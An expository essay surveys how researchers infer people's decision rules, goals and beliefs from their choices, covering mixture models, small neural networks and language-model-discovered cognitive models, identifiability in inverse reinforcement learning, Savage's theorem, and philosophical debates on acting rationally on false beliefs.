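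Mu and colleagues gave the same tasks to several versions of ChatGPT, all since replaced by newer models. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people on the Wisconsin task and 21.9% less efficient on Holt and Smith's. GPT-4 performed about as well as people, GPT-4o did 1% and 3.5% better than people, and o1 scored close to 100% in a smaller test. The written answers suggest why the early versions went wrong. GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, while GPT-4 usually recognised that Bayes' rule applied but made algebra mistakes. Mu and colleagues treat these answers as evidence of how the models reasoned. This assumes that the written steps produced the choice, which was not quite true of the tennis players who described where they aimed.

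### Strategies in repeated games

Assigning everyone to their best-fitting rule makes people look more consistent than they are, because some of their slips will happen to match another rule on the list. A *mixture model* avoids this by estimating what share of the population uses each rule, without deciding who uses which. The likelihood is

L = Π Σ wₖ P(choices of person i | rule k)

where the product runs over people, the sum runs over rules, and *w*ₖ is the share of people who use rule *k*. When El-Gamal and Grether refitted their data in this way, the shares were 66% for Bayes' rule and 34% for representativeness, close to their earlier figures.

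The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette have used mixture models to estimate how people play the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each candidate rule specifies what to do after every possible history of play. One rule is to always cooperate, and another is to always defect. A player using *tit for tat* cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until someone defects, and always defects after that.

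Suppose a woman plays eight rounds with a partner who defects only in round 5, and she defects only in round 6. With an error rate of 10%, her choices are 81 times as likely under tit for tat as under grim trigger, because a grim trigger player would have kept defecting in rounds 7 and 8. They are only 9 times as likely under tit for tat as under always cooperating, because a player who always cooperates could have made the same choices with a single error in round 6.

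The conclusion about her also depends on how common each rule is among other people. If the four rules are equally common, there is an 89% chance that she plays tit for tat. If 80% of people always cooperate, 10% play tit for tat and 10% play grim trigger, the chance is only 53%.

If her partner had never defected, the observer could not have told these three rules apart, however long the game lasted. To learn what people would do after a defection, researchers need to either use games in which defections happen or ask players to write down a complete plan beforehand.

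### What people look at

When two rules lead to the same choices, an observer can sometimes tell which one a person is using by recording what information they look up. Psychologists call this *process tracing*. They may hide each piece of information in an on-screen box that the person clicks to open, or track the person's eye movements.

In the bingo task, the experimenters could print the prior on a card and leave it face down. Bayes' rule and representativeness nearly always lead to the same choice, but only Bayes' rule requires the student to turn over the card. Leaving the card face down is stronger evidence than turning it over, because a student can't use a prior she hasn't seen but can easily look at it and then ignore it. Suppose students who use the prior turn over the card 95% of the time, and students who ignore the prior turn it over 70% of the time out of curiosity. Each time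 a student leaves the card face down, the odds that she is ignoring the prior rise sixfold (30/5). After three such rounds they have risen by a factor of 216, even if all her choices fit both rules. If she turns over the card in all three rounds, the odds that she is using the prior rise by a factor of only about 2.5.

Recording which information people look up can also change their behaviour. Turning over a card takes a little effort, so some students who would have used a prior written on the blackboard may not bother to look at one on a card. The records can be misleading, too, if someone remembers or guesses what a card said.

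### Letting a small network find the rule

All of these methods need someone to think of the right rule. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* describes this as a general difficulty in science, because it is harder to create new models than to evaluate existing ones. Researchers have recently begun to automate the search for rules.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used very small recurrent networks to predict the choices of people and animals who were learning which options paid off. These networks keep a few numbers in memory, update them after each choice and its outcome, and convert them into choice probabilities by softmax. Most hand-made models of learning work the same way, except that their designers decide in advance what each number means and how to update it, whereas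 the network learns this from the data.

In animals, networks with one to four of these numbers predicted choices better than any of more than 30 hand-made models, though the improvement was sometimes modest. When Ji-An and colleagues simulated animals whose rule they knew, the networks predicted choices about as well as the true rule did. So if a network clearly outperforms every rule on a researcher's list, the true rule is probably not on the list.

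Ji-An and colleagues could also work out what some of the networks had learned by plotting how each outcome changed the preference for one option over the other. Two monkeys had to choose between an option that paid off 70% of the time and one that paid off 30% of the time, and these chances switched without warning. In standard models, an option's value falls towards zero when it fails to pay. In the network fitted to one monkey, the value moved towards that of the other option. Suppose the left option is valued at 0.8 and the right at 0.3, and each failure closes half of the remaining gap. After four failures on the left, the left option's value is 0.05 in the standard model, which produces a strong preference for the right. In the monkey's network it is about 0.33, which produces almost no preference. When the researchers added this mechanism to a standard model, it predicted almost as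 well as the network.

Even tiny networks need a lot of data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in most hand-made models, and the networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal to outperform those models. The human participants had made only 150 to 200 choices each, so Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large one. The small networks also outperformed the hand-made models, but the best ones had 5 to 20 units, which makes them harder to interpret. A network trained this way also reflects, to some extent, the habits of people other than the one it describes.

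### Rules written as programs

A rule written as a short computer program may be easier to understand than a neural network. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, had a language model write such programs and repeatedly modify them, keeping those that best predicted the choices of humans and animals. For each of three species, these programs outperformed the best hand-made models.

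*Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes a shorter search, in which a language model proposes three models in each of ten rounds and receives a score for each. The score rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters but doesn't adjust for the number of models tried, so the best of the 30 will look good partly by luck. Researchers can guard against this by testing the best model on people whose data weren't used in the search.

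In the preprint *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) did this with half of the subjects in each of five datasets. The table shows how much better their best-fitting programs predicted choices than the hand-made model and a neural network did. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the typical probabilities that two models gave to the subject's actual choice.

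| Subjects and task | Against hand-made model | Against neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, simple choice | +0.5 | no significant difference |
| Fruit flies | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Monkeys | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step choice | +1.4 | +0.2 |

The gain is large for people and small but consistent for the others. Kasenberg and colleagues say that earlier searches of this kind used simpler methods and did not match neural networks.

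But the programs that predicted best were long and repetitive. By a standard estimate of how much effort a programmer would need to understand them, they were almost 13 times as complex as the hand-made models. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs that predicted nearly as well. By the same estimate, the simplest were about 60% as complex as the hand-made models, and most of the programs still predicted better than those models did. The researchers found the simplest programs easy to follow, but often couldn't fully understand the most accurate of the simplified ones. These were their own judgements, and other readers might find the programs harder.

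People can misinterpret a program even when it is readable. In the human task, people chose among four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. The programs appeared to adjust the value of the chosen key gradually after each reward, as most theories of learning assume. But when the researchers removed parts of the programs to see which mattered, they found that the latest reward could replace the old value entirely. The values of the other keys drifted towards the average of recent rewards.

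The discovered rule predicts, surprisingly, that a high reward from a key can later make a person more likely to switch to another key. Suppose someone presses the same key twice and gets 80 points and then 50. Under the rule, the key is now worth 50, while the 80 has raised the value of the other three keys. A gradual learner would still give the pressed key some credit for the 80. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found the predicted pattern in people's choices.

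## Can goals, beliefs and errors be told apart?

The rule that Kasenberg and colleagues discovered predicts which of four keys a person will press, but it doesn't explain why a high reward from one key should raise the value of the other three. The person may believe that the keys get better and worse together. She may like variety and feel freer to look for it after a good result. Or she may misremember which key gave which reward. If these explanations all lead to the same presses, recording more presses won't help us choose between them. An explanation is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Whether goals, beliefs and errors are identifiable depends on what the observer can see and is willing to assume.

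### Enjoying the work or wanting the result

Suppose a student can either study this evening and pass tomorrow's exam, or watch a film and fail. Studying may bore her (−2 units of utility) while passing matters to her (+5), or she may enjoy studying (+3) and not care about the exam. If the film and failing are worth 0 to her, studying is better by 3 in both cases. Under softmax with a noise parameter of 1, both explanations therefore predict that she will study on 95% of such evenings.

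The second set of rewards comes from the first by *reward shaping*. Give every state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and replace the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person receives the discounted potential of the state she is going to and pays back the potential of the state she is leaving. If she passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the additions come to

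−Φ(s₀) + βΦ(s₁) − βΦ(s₁) + β²Φ(s₂) − β²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where she starts. Every plan's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best plan stays the same. In the student's case there is no discounting, and the potential is 5 for passing and 0 for every other state. These potentials move the 5 units from passing the exam to studying for it.

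Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never changes which decision rules are optimal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal rules unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal rules in a particular task.

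For softmax behaviour, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit. Let π be the person's decision rule and let *v* give any number at all to each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that rule, and *v*(*s*) is how much the person expects from state *s* onwards. Every reward that fits has this form. An observer who knows all the choice probabilities therefore still knows nothing about how good each state is for the person. If *v* is zero everywhere, the reward is just σ log π(*a* | *s*), which amounts to the claim that she likes whatever she often does. As Rawat and Rust point out, this reward fits anyone's behaviour perfectly.

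This matters only when conditions change. Suppose the college passes everyone. The student who is bored by studying then has no reason to do it and will study on only 12% of evenings, while the student who enjoys it will carry on at 95%. Shaping preserves behaviour only if the new rewards are recalculated with the new transition probabilities, and an observer who has already settled on a reward can't do that.

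### A likelier loss or a larger one

So far the observer has known what the student believes. When beliefs are unknown too, they can be exchanged for utilities. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state, *p*(*s*), by the utility of the action in that state, *u*(*a*, *s*). For any other probabilities *q*(*s*) that are above zero,

p(s) u(a, s) = q(s) × [ u(a, s) p(s)/q(s) ]

so a person with beliefs *q* and the utilities in the square brackets will make all the same choices.

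In the umbrella example, suppose Ann believes there is a 25% chance of rain and loses 5 units of utility if she gets wet, while Beth believes there is a 10% chance and loses 12.5. Both have an expected loss of 1.25. For them to agree in every choice, all of Beth's utilities have to be 2.5 times Ann's on wet days and 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83, times Ann's on dry days. For example, if carrying the umbrella lowers Ann's utility by 1 in any weather, it has to lower Beth's by 2.5 on wet days and 0.83 on dry ones, so her expected loss from carrying it is also 1.

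Bets can't separate beliefs from goals if the value of money also depends on the outcome being bet on. Ann would pay up to 25p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Beth would pay the same although she thinks rain is less likely, because a pound is worth three times as much to her on a wet day, perhaps because she then needs a taxi.

Savage's theorem of 1954 seems to rule this out. In his system, an act gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. If a woman prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if the home team wins, she must think that rain is more likely. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility for each outcome, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

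This works only if £10 is worth the same to her in every state. The axioms require her to prefer £10 to £5 whether or not it rains, and Beth does, because multiplying all her wet-day utilities by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But no axiom requires the difference between £5 and £10 to matter equally on wet and dry days. Savage's utilities depend only on outcomes and cannot vary with the weather, so the theorem gives Beth a probability of 25%, although she believes 10%.

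Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, point out that a person's choices fix a unique probability only once we assume which outcomes are worth the same to him in every state. Suppose that next month a pound will buy either two dollars or one, and a man is indifferent between winning £1 if the pound is strong and winning £1 if it is weak. If a pound is always worth the same to him, he must think the two equally likely. But in dollars, the first bet pays $2 and the second pays $1. If a dollar is always worth the same to him, he must think the chance of a strong pound is one in three. Both answers fit all his choices among such bets.

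Savage's assumption is least plausible for events that matter a lot to the person. Suppose a man correctly believes that he has a 10% chance of falling seriously ill next year, and money would be worth twice as much to him if he did. He would pay up to about 18p for a ticket that pays £1 if he is ill. An analyst who relied on the assumption would conclude that the man overestimates his risk of illness, and might advise him to cancel his insurance.

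### Seven unknowns and two observations

Both ambiguities appear in even the smallest sequential problem. Suppose the retired man wakes up each day either at home or at his sister's house, and decides whether to stay or leave. The observer can learn two numbers, how often he leaves home and how often he leaves his sister's house.

Seven unknowns lie behind these. Two are rewards, one for leaving each place, measured relative to staying. Four are beliefs about where he will end up, one for trying to stay and one for trying to leave in each place. He may try to leave and fail, because the bus may not come. The seventh is his discount factor. Rawat and Rust's general formula gives 11 unknowns for a problem of this size, but it counts the probabilities of the two destinations separately even though they must add up to 1.

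Even seven is an undercount, because it is based on the assumptions that the reward for staying in each place and the amount of noise are known, and that the man plans well.

### A chess player who wants to lose

Researchers usually assume a link between reward and behaviour before they look at the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this link the *behavioural model*, and describes perfect optimisation, softmax choice and maximum causal entropy as common versions.

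Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming a particular planner. They write *p*(*R*) for the decision rule that a planner *p* produces from a reward *R*, and call *p* and *R* *compatible* with a person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's decision rule. To make the observer's task easier, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

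Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every decision rule, given a suitable planner. The short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the given decision rule, π, whatever the person wants.

The table shows some compatible pairs for a chess player who usually wins but sometimes blunders.

| Planner | Reward | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Looks a few moves ahead | Winning | She wants to win and sometimes miscalculates |
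| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and simply moves as she does |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly these moves, including the blunders |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | She hates every move she makes, and always chooses the worst |
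| Plans for the opposite of what she wants | Losing | She wants to lose, and plays as if she wanted to win |

The last pair comes from the first by reversing both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so when it is given the reversed reward, the two changes of sign cancel and −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Watching her play draughts or tennis wouldn't help, because a woman who wants to lose but plans for the opposite would fail to lose at those too. This makes the problem harder than reward shaping, where a change of environment can show which reward is right.

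It also limits how well anyone can be sure of helping her. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if any reward could be the true one, then whatever a helper does will, under some reward, fall short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Suppose a coach can raise or lower the player's chance of winning by up to 40 percentage points, but doesn't know whether she wants to win or lose. If the coach raises it by 40 and she wanted to lose, the result is 80 points from the best one. If the coach does nothing, the result is 40 points from the best one whichever she wanted, and no other choice guarantees a smaller shortfall.

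### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and they normally pick the simpler one. Someone could claim, for example, that invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations describe. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, points out that no observation could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but that this is harmless because both make the same predictions. Preferences are different because a helper acts on them. A reader's reply gives the example of someone who avoids heroin but would probably want it after trying it. An observer could treat the avoidance as a mistake and the wanting as the true preference. This interpretation fits the person's behaviour as well as the usual one, but would lead to very different help.

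Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program for a compatible planner and reward needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward, to produce the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A program for the behaviour can also be extended with two instructions, one that rewards the moves the player makes and one that picks the action with the highest reward. This gives the pair in which she wants exactly the moves she makes. The three odd pairs in the middle of the table are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing the sensible pair takes two changes of sign, so the player who wants to lose is about as simple as the one who wants to win.

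The argument depends on what "about as simple" means, since the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes thousands. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above add no more than some number of bits *c*, and they leave the acceptable size of *c* to intuition. This definition comes close to assuming the result, but it is easy to defend in practice because ordinary programming languages can express all these conversions in a few lines. Anyone who invented a language to favour the sensible pair would also first need to know which pair was sensible.

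The size of *c* is a more serious worry. A prior that favours simplicity typically halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. A NeurIPS referee raised a similar objection to the submitted draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), saying that the constant could be large and asking for an upper bound. In most research, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Here the observer already knows all the behaviour there is, so there are no further data to offset even a small advantage.

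For the reversed pair, though, it is hard to see how simplicity could reliably favour the woman who wants to win. A program that finds the worst move is as short as one that finds the best, and losing at chess is as easy to define as winning.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people has to specify how much of each price was preference and how much was error. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires information beyond the behaviour itself, since people disagree about what counts as an error.

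However, a short definition of error might be enough to extract all of these amounts from the behaviour. It could include the rule that a number a person knows to be irrelevant should make no difference. Nobody has yet found a complete definition, but that is only weak evidence that there isn't one. The referee was nevertheless convinced by the reply to a similar objection about the draft. Armstrong and Mindermann say that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't help much either, because the odd pairs can also be written to run quickly.

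### What each remedy costs

Observers do reach sensible conclusions about other people, so they must be relying on more than the behaviour. Economists most often assume rational expectations. In the example of the retired man, this sets the four beliefs equal to the true probabilities. If the economist also assumes a discount factor, only the two rewards remain to be estimated from two observed frequencies, and there is exactly one solution. However, any false belief then appears in the estimates as a preference, as it did for the drivers who overestimated how much time the toll road saved.

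That solution also depends on an *anchor*, an action in each state whose reward the economist claims to know. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". Suppose an economist studying the student sets the rewards for the film, passing and failing all at zero. The resulting estimates will fit her behaviour perfectly and imply that she enjoys studying. If she in fact finds studying boring and wants to pass, the economist will predict that she studies on 95% of evenings after the college starts passing everyone, but she will study on 12%. It is better to know the whole reward, because the observer can then estimate beliefs instead, as with the tennis players, but few people outside sport have such an obvious goal.

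Observing the person in more than one environment replaces some of these assumptions with data. At the college where everyone passes, the student's choices show how much she likes studying for its own sake. If she studies on 12% of evenings, the log odds are −2, so her reward for studying itself is −2. At the original college the log odds were 3, so her reward for passing must be 5. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors and the person has the same reward in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments to be enough.

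An experimenter who could choose the environments freely would not need many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the number of experiments grows only logarithmically. But most observers must use whatever differences between environments they find, and these may be too small. Suppose students at the second college who watch the film still have a 10% chance of passing. The bored student would then study on 92% of evenings and the one who enjoys it on 95%, and it would take a few hundred evenings to tell them apart.

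Cao and colleagues also assume that both the observer and the person know the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the amount of noise. Getting a single answer doesn't show that these assumptions are right. In a small test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), the observer saw two experts but didn't know their discount factors. For every combination of discount factors the researchers tried, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards gave poor results in new tasks. Observing behaviour in extra environments also can't identify the chess player who wants to lose.

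A more direct way to learn what people believe is to ask them. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should ask people how likely they think future events are, instead of assuming that they know the true probabilities. For the retired man, four good answers would remove four of the seven unknowns. But people may answer carelessly, or may act on beliefs they can't describe, as the tennis players perhaps did. Paying for accuracy encourages care but brings back the problem with Savage's theorem. Beth believes the chance of rain is 10%, but if she is paid for accurate forecasts, she does best by reporting 25%, because money is worth more to her when it rains.

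Researchers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but they would have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" really represented that. With a human brain, they would first have to find which activity represents the chance of winning, which would require assumptions about what the person believes and wants.

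Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Even a weak one can help a lot. Assuming that people usually do better than chance by their own standards is enough to dismiss the idea that the chess player wants to lose. Harder cases need more controversial assumptions. The hyperbolic discounting model of the man's film-watching assumes that he really wants the early night he plans and that watching the film is a lapse. Someone else might say that he makes austere plans because he forgets how much he enjoys films, and his choices don't show which explanation is right.

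People often share such assumptions, which is why they usually agree about what a stranger in the street is trying to do. But sometimes their assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate Savage's axioms. They disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

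An observer can avoid much of this by asking only questions that have the same answer under every explanation that fits. If someone paid the student an amount worth 1 unit for each evening she watched the film, studying would be better by 2 instead of 3, and she would study on 88% of evenings whether or not she enjoys studying. The effect of passing everyone does depend on why she studies, because it changes what studying leads to. According to Rawat and Rust, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) found important classes of predictions that don't depend on which explanation is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* provides a general way to check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use.

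Sometimes an observer can only narrow an agent's beliefs to a range. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out such ranges for AI systems. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts what each will do for ordinary patients. Of every 100 patients, 40 have good blood pressure. All 40 would do well on treatment A, and 20 of them would do well on treatment B. Suppose doctors now give everyone a second drug that produces good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 patients respond in that condition, so the system could expect anything from none to all of them to do well. In total, it may expect between 40 and 100 patients to do well on A and between 20 and 80 on B. Because these ranges overlap, an observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

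If 90 of the patients already had good blood pressure, and 80 of them did well on A and 40 on B, the ranges would be 80 to 90 for A and 40 to 50 for B, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in simple cases like this one, an observer can rule out a choice exactly when its whole range lies below the range of some alternative.

This approach leaves many important questions without a safe answer, such as whether a student would be better off if the college passed everyone. The student who is bored by studying would be, while the one who enjoys it wouldn't care. Bellot and colleagues likewise prove that one cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

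### Is there a rational chooser to find?

All of these remedies assume that a true reward exists. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt this. They criticise behavioural economists who try to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

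Suppose a man buys whichever of two cheeses is at eye level. An economist who wants to remove the effect of the shelf has to say which cheese he would choose without it. But the cheeses have to be placed somewhere, and the man may have no preference between them apart from their position. The experiment with social security numbers raises the same doubt, because the people in it may have had no fixed price in mind that the irrelevant digits could distort. If so, no fact about them makes one combination of planner and reward the right one.

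This is most convincing for choices that people care little about or have rarely made. The man with no preference between the cheeses may still clearly want to keep his job, and that goal explains much of what he does on weekday mornings.

One reply draws on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On his view, someone has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict their behaviour by treating them as mostly rational and working out what they would believe and want. Nothing in their head needs to look like a utility function. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes. On Dennett's view, the chess player doesn't secretly want to lose, because attributing goals to people partly means treating them as mostly rational. The normative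 assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for is then built into the idea of a goal. But the view implies that if a man's choices depend only on how the shelf is arranged, there may be nothing more to discover about which cheese he prefers.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a more literal view. They argue that economists should treat beliefs and preferences as physicists treat electrons, which nobody can see directly but which physicists accept because their best theories need them. On this view, choices are evidence of a person's state of mind, but not the only evidence. Ann and Beth make all the same choices about umbrellas and bets, but Beth should be more surprised when it rains. The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* also holds that two descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

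This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a question about beliefs is meaningless if choices can't settle it. It is less effective against Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who can accept that people really have beliefs and desires but deny that these fit together as the theory requires. The man in the shop may really want one cheese today and the other tomorrow, after someone has rearranged the shelf.

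## Is it rational to act on a false or unreasonable belief?

Even if an observer knows what a person wants and believes, it may be unclear whether the person acted rationally, because the belief may be false or the person may have had no good grounds for it. Philosophers often discuss this problem using an example from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He mixes it with tonic and drinks it.

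Williams described a man who wants gin and wrongly believes that a bottle contains it. He thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the stuff, although the man thinks he has one. But the man's wish and belief explain what he does, just as they would if the bottle contained gin. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink but is, "relative to his false belief, acting rationally". Parfit (2001) also distinguishes having a reason to do something from being rational to do it. Someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. And if a dangerous treatment would save a patient's life but she doesn't know this, she would be irrational to take it, although it is what she has most reason to do.

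### Three standards

Williams did not say why the man believed the bottle contained gin. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, compare two versions of the story. In one, the man orders a gin and tonic in a bar, and the barman gives him petrol that looks and smells like gin. In the other, he finds a glass in a garage and believes it contains gin, although the liquid looks and smells like petrol.

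We can judge what he does by three standards: which act is best given what is true (*fact-relative*), given what the person's evidence supports (*evidence-relative*), or given what the person believes (*belief-relative*). The table shows the best act by each standard.

| Standard | In the bar | In the garage |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| Evidence-relative | Drink | Don't drink |
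| Belief-relative | Drink | Drink |

Only the evidence-relative standard treats the two situations differently.

The standards can also give different verdicts when someone knows that she is uncertain. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, discussed a doctor who must choose between three drugs. In Feldman's version, she is Dr Jill and her patient is John. Drug A would relieve John's illness but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson was asking what a doctor morally ought to do, but the case is equally useful for thinking about rationality.

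Let a complete cure be worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000. Suppose that B is in fact the cure, and that Jill's evidence makes B and C equally likely to be. The expected value of A is 8, and for both B and C it is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495

Jill should prescribe B by the fact-relative standard and A by the evidence-relative standard. She should also prescribe A by the belief-relative standard if she believes what her evidence supports. But suppose she has a vivid dream about drug B and wakes up 99.9% sure that it is the cure. Given this belief, the expected value of B is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so she should now prescribe B by the belief-relative standard. If she were less than about 99.8% sure, she should still prescribe A by that standard.

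Before the dream, Jill knows that A is not the best drug, because either B or C would be better. If she prescribes A, she knows that she is failing the fact-relative standard, yet A is obviously the sensible choice. A later inquiry could use the fact-relative standard to establish which drug would have been best, but Jill can't use it to make her decision. Feldman doubts that expected utility is a much more practical guide. Doctors can indeed rarely calculate it as easily as in this example.

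### The smoker

In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit discusses a man who wants to smoke because he irrationally believes that smoking is good for his health. Both the facts and the man's evidence count against smoking. Parfit nevertheless says that the man's desire is rational, even though his belief is not, because he would have a good reason to smoke if the belief were true.

*Inherited irrationality* (2009), a philosophy blog post, objects that whatever is based on an irrational belief is usually irrational too. If the man's belief leads him to conclude that his chain-smoking uncle is unusually healthy, that conclusion is irrational, even though it follows from the belief. It is hard to see why his desire to smoke should be different. Given his evidence, he also ought to believe that he has no reason to smoke, and it seems strange to call smoking rational for someone who ought to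 believe that it isn't.

Parfit could reply that smoking makes sense for the man until he believes what he ought to. Parfit accepts that the man is irrational when he wants to smoke, but only in the weak sense that he has an unreasonable belief at the time. As *Inherited irrationality* points out, the man is also irrational in that sense when he eats his dinner, although the belief explains only why he smokes. Even if all the medical evidence turned out to be misleading and smoking was healthy, he would still have been foolish to smoke.

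Parfit answers that practical irrationality is a failure to respond to real or apparent practical reasons. The smoker responds well to what he takes to be the facts, and he failed only in how he dealt with the evidence. *Inherited irrationality* agrees that his desire adds no new mistake to the one in his belief. So the dispute is partly about whether that one mistake counts against his belief alone or also against his desire. It also affects whether we can criticise the man for smoking, or only for what he believes about it.

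### Why the facts can't be the standard

The best-known argument for the belief-relative standard starts from the idea that rationality depends only on a person's mind:

1. People with the same mental states are equally rational.
2. A false belief may be faultless, and the person who has it may be in the same mental state as someone whose belief is true.
3. So how rational people are cannot depend on facts outside their minds.

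The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) retells John Broome's example of Lois, who is about to eat a piece of fish that contains salmonella but has no way of knowing this. Suppose another woman, with exactly the same thoughts and experiences, is about to eat a piece of fish that is safe. Only Lois will be ill tomorrow, but it would be unfair to call her less rational than the other woman.

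This is a good argument against the fact-relative standard of rationality, but it does not show that the belief-relative standard is right. The drinkers in the bar and the garage have the same belief and desire, but they are not in the same mental state, because only the man in the garage has smelled petrol. Someone who prefers the evidence-relative standard can therefore accept the argument and still say that only the man in the garage is irrational. To rule this out, the first premise would have to be that people with the same *beliefs and desires* are equally rational. Anyone who thinks the man in the garage is less rational than the man in the bar will reject that premise.

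The argument is a problem for some accounts of evidence. Suppose that reasons are facts, and that being rational means responding to them. A man who has been given gin can respond to the fact that it is gin, but the man in the bar can't, because his drink isn't gin. One solution is that both men respond to the fact that the drink looks and smells like gin. González de Prado Salas rejects this solution in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts* and argues that people can be rational by responding to *apparent reasons*. Many philosophers take these to be the reasons a person would have if their beliefs were true, which leads back to the belief-relative standard. Sylvan points out a broader alternative in *What apparent reasons appear to be*, on which perception can also make something appear to be a reason. The smell of petrol would then count against drinking, whatever the man in the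 garage believed.

### The case for evidence

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord argue that being rational means responding correctly to the reasons that one's evidence makes available. This explains what is wrong with drinking in the garage and fits how people judge beliefs. A woman who believes in fairies at the bottom of her garden does not become reasonable by making her beliefs about fairies consistent. Most philosophers who study knowledge accept that rational beliefs have to fit the evidence, and it would be surprising if actions based on beliefs were exempt.

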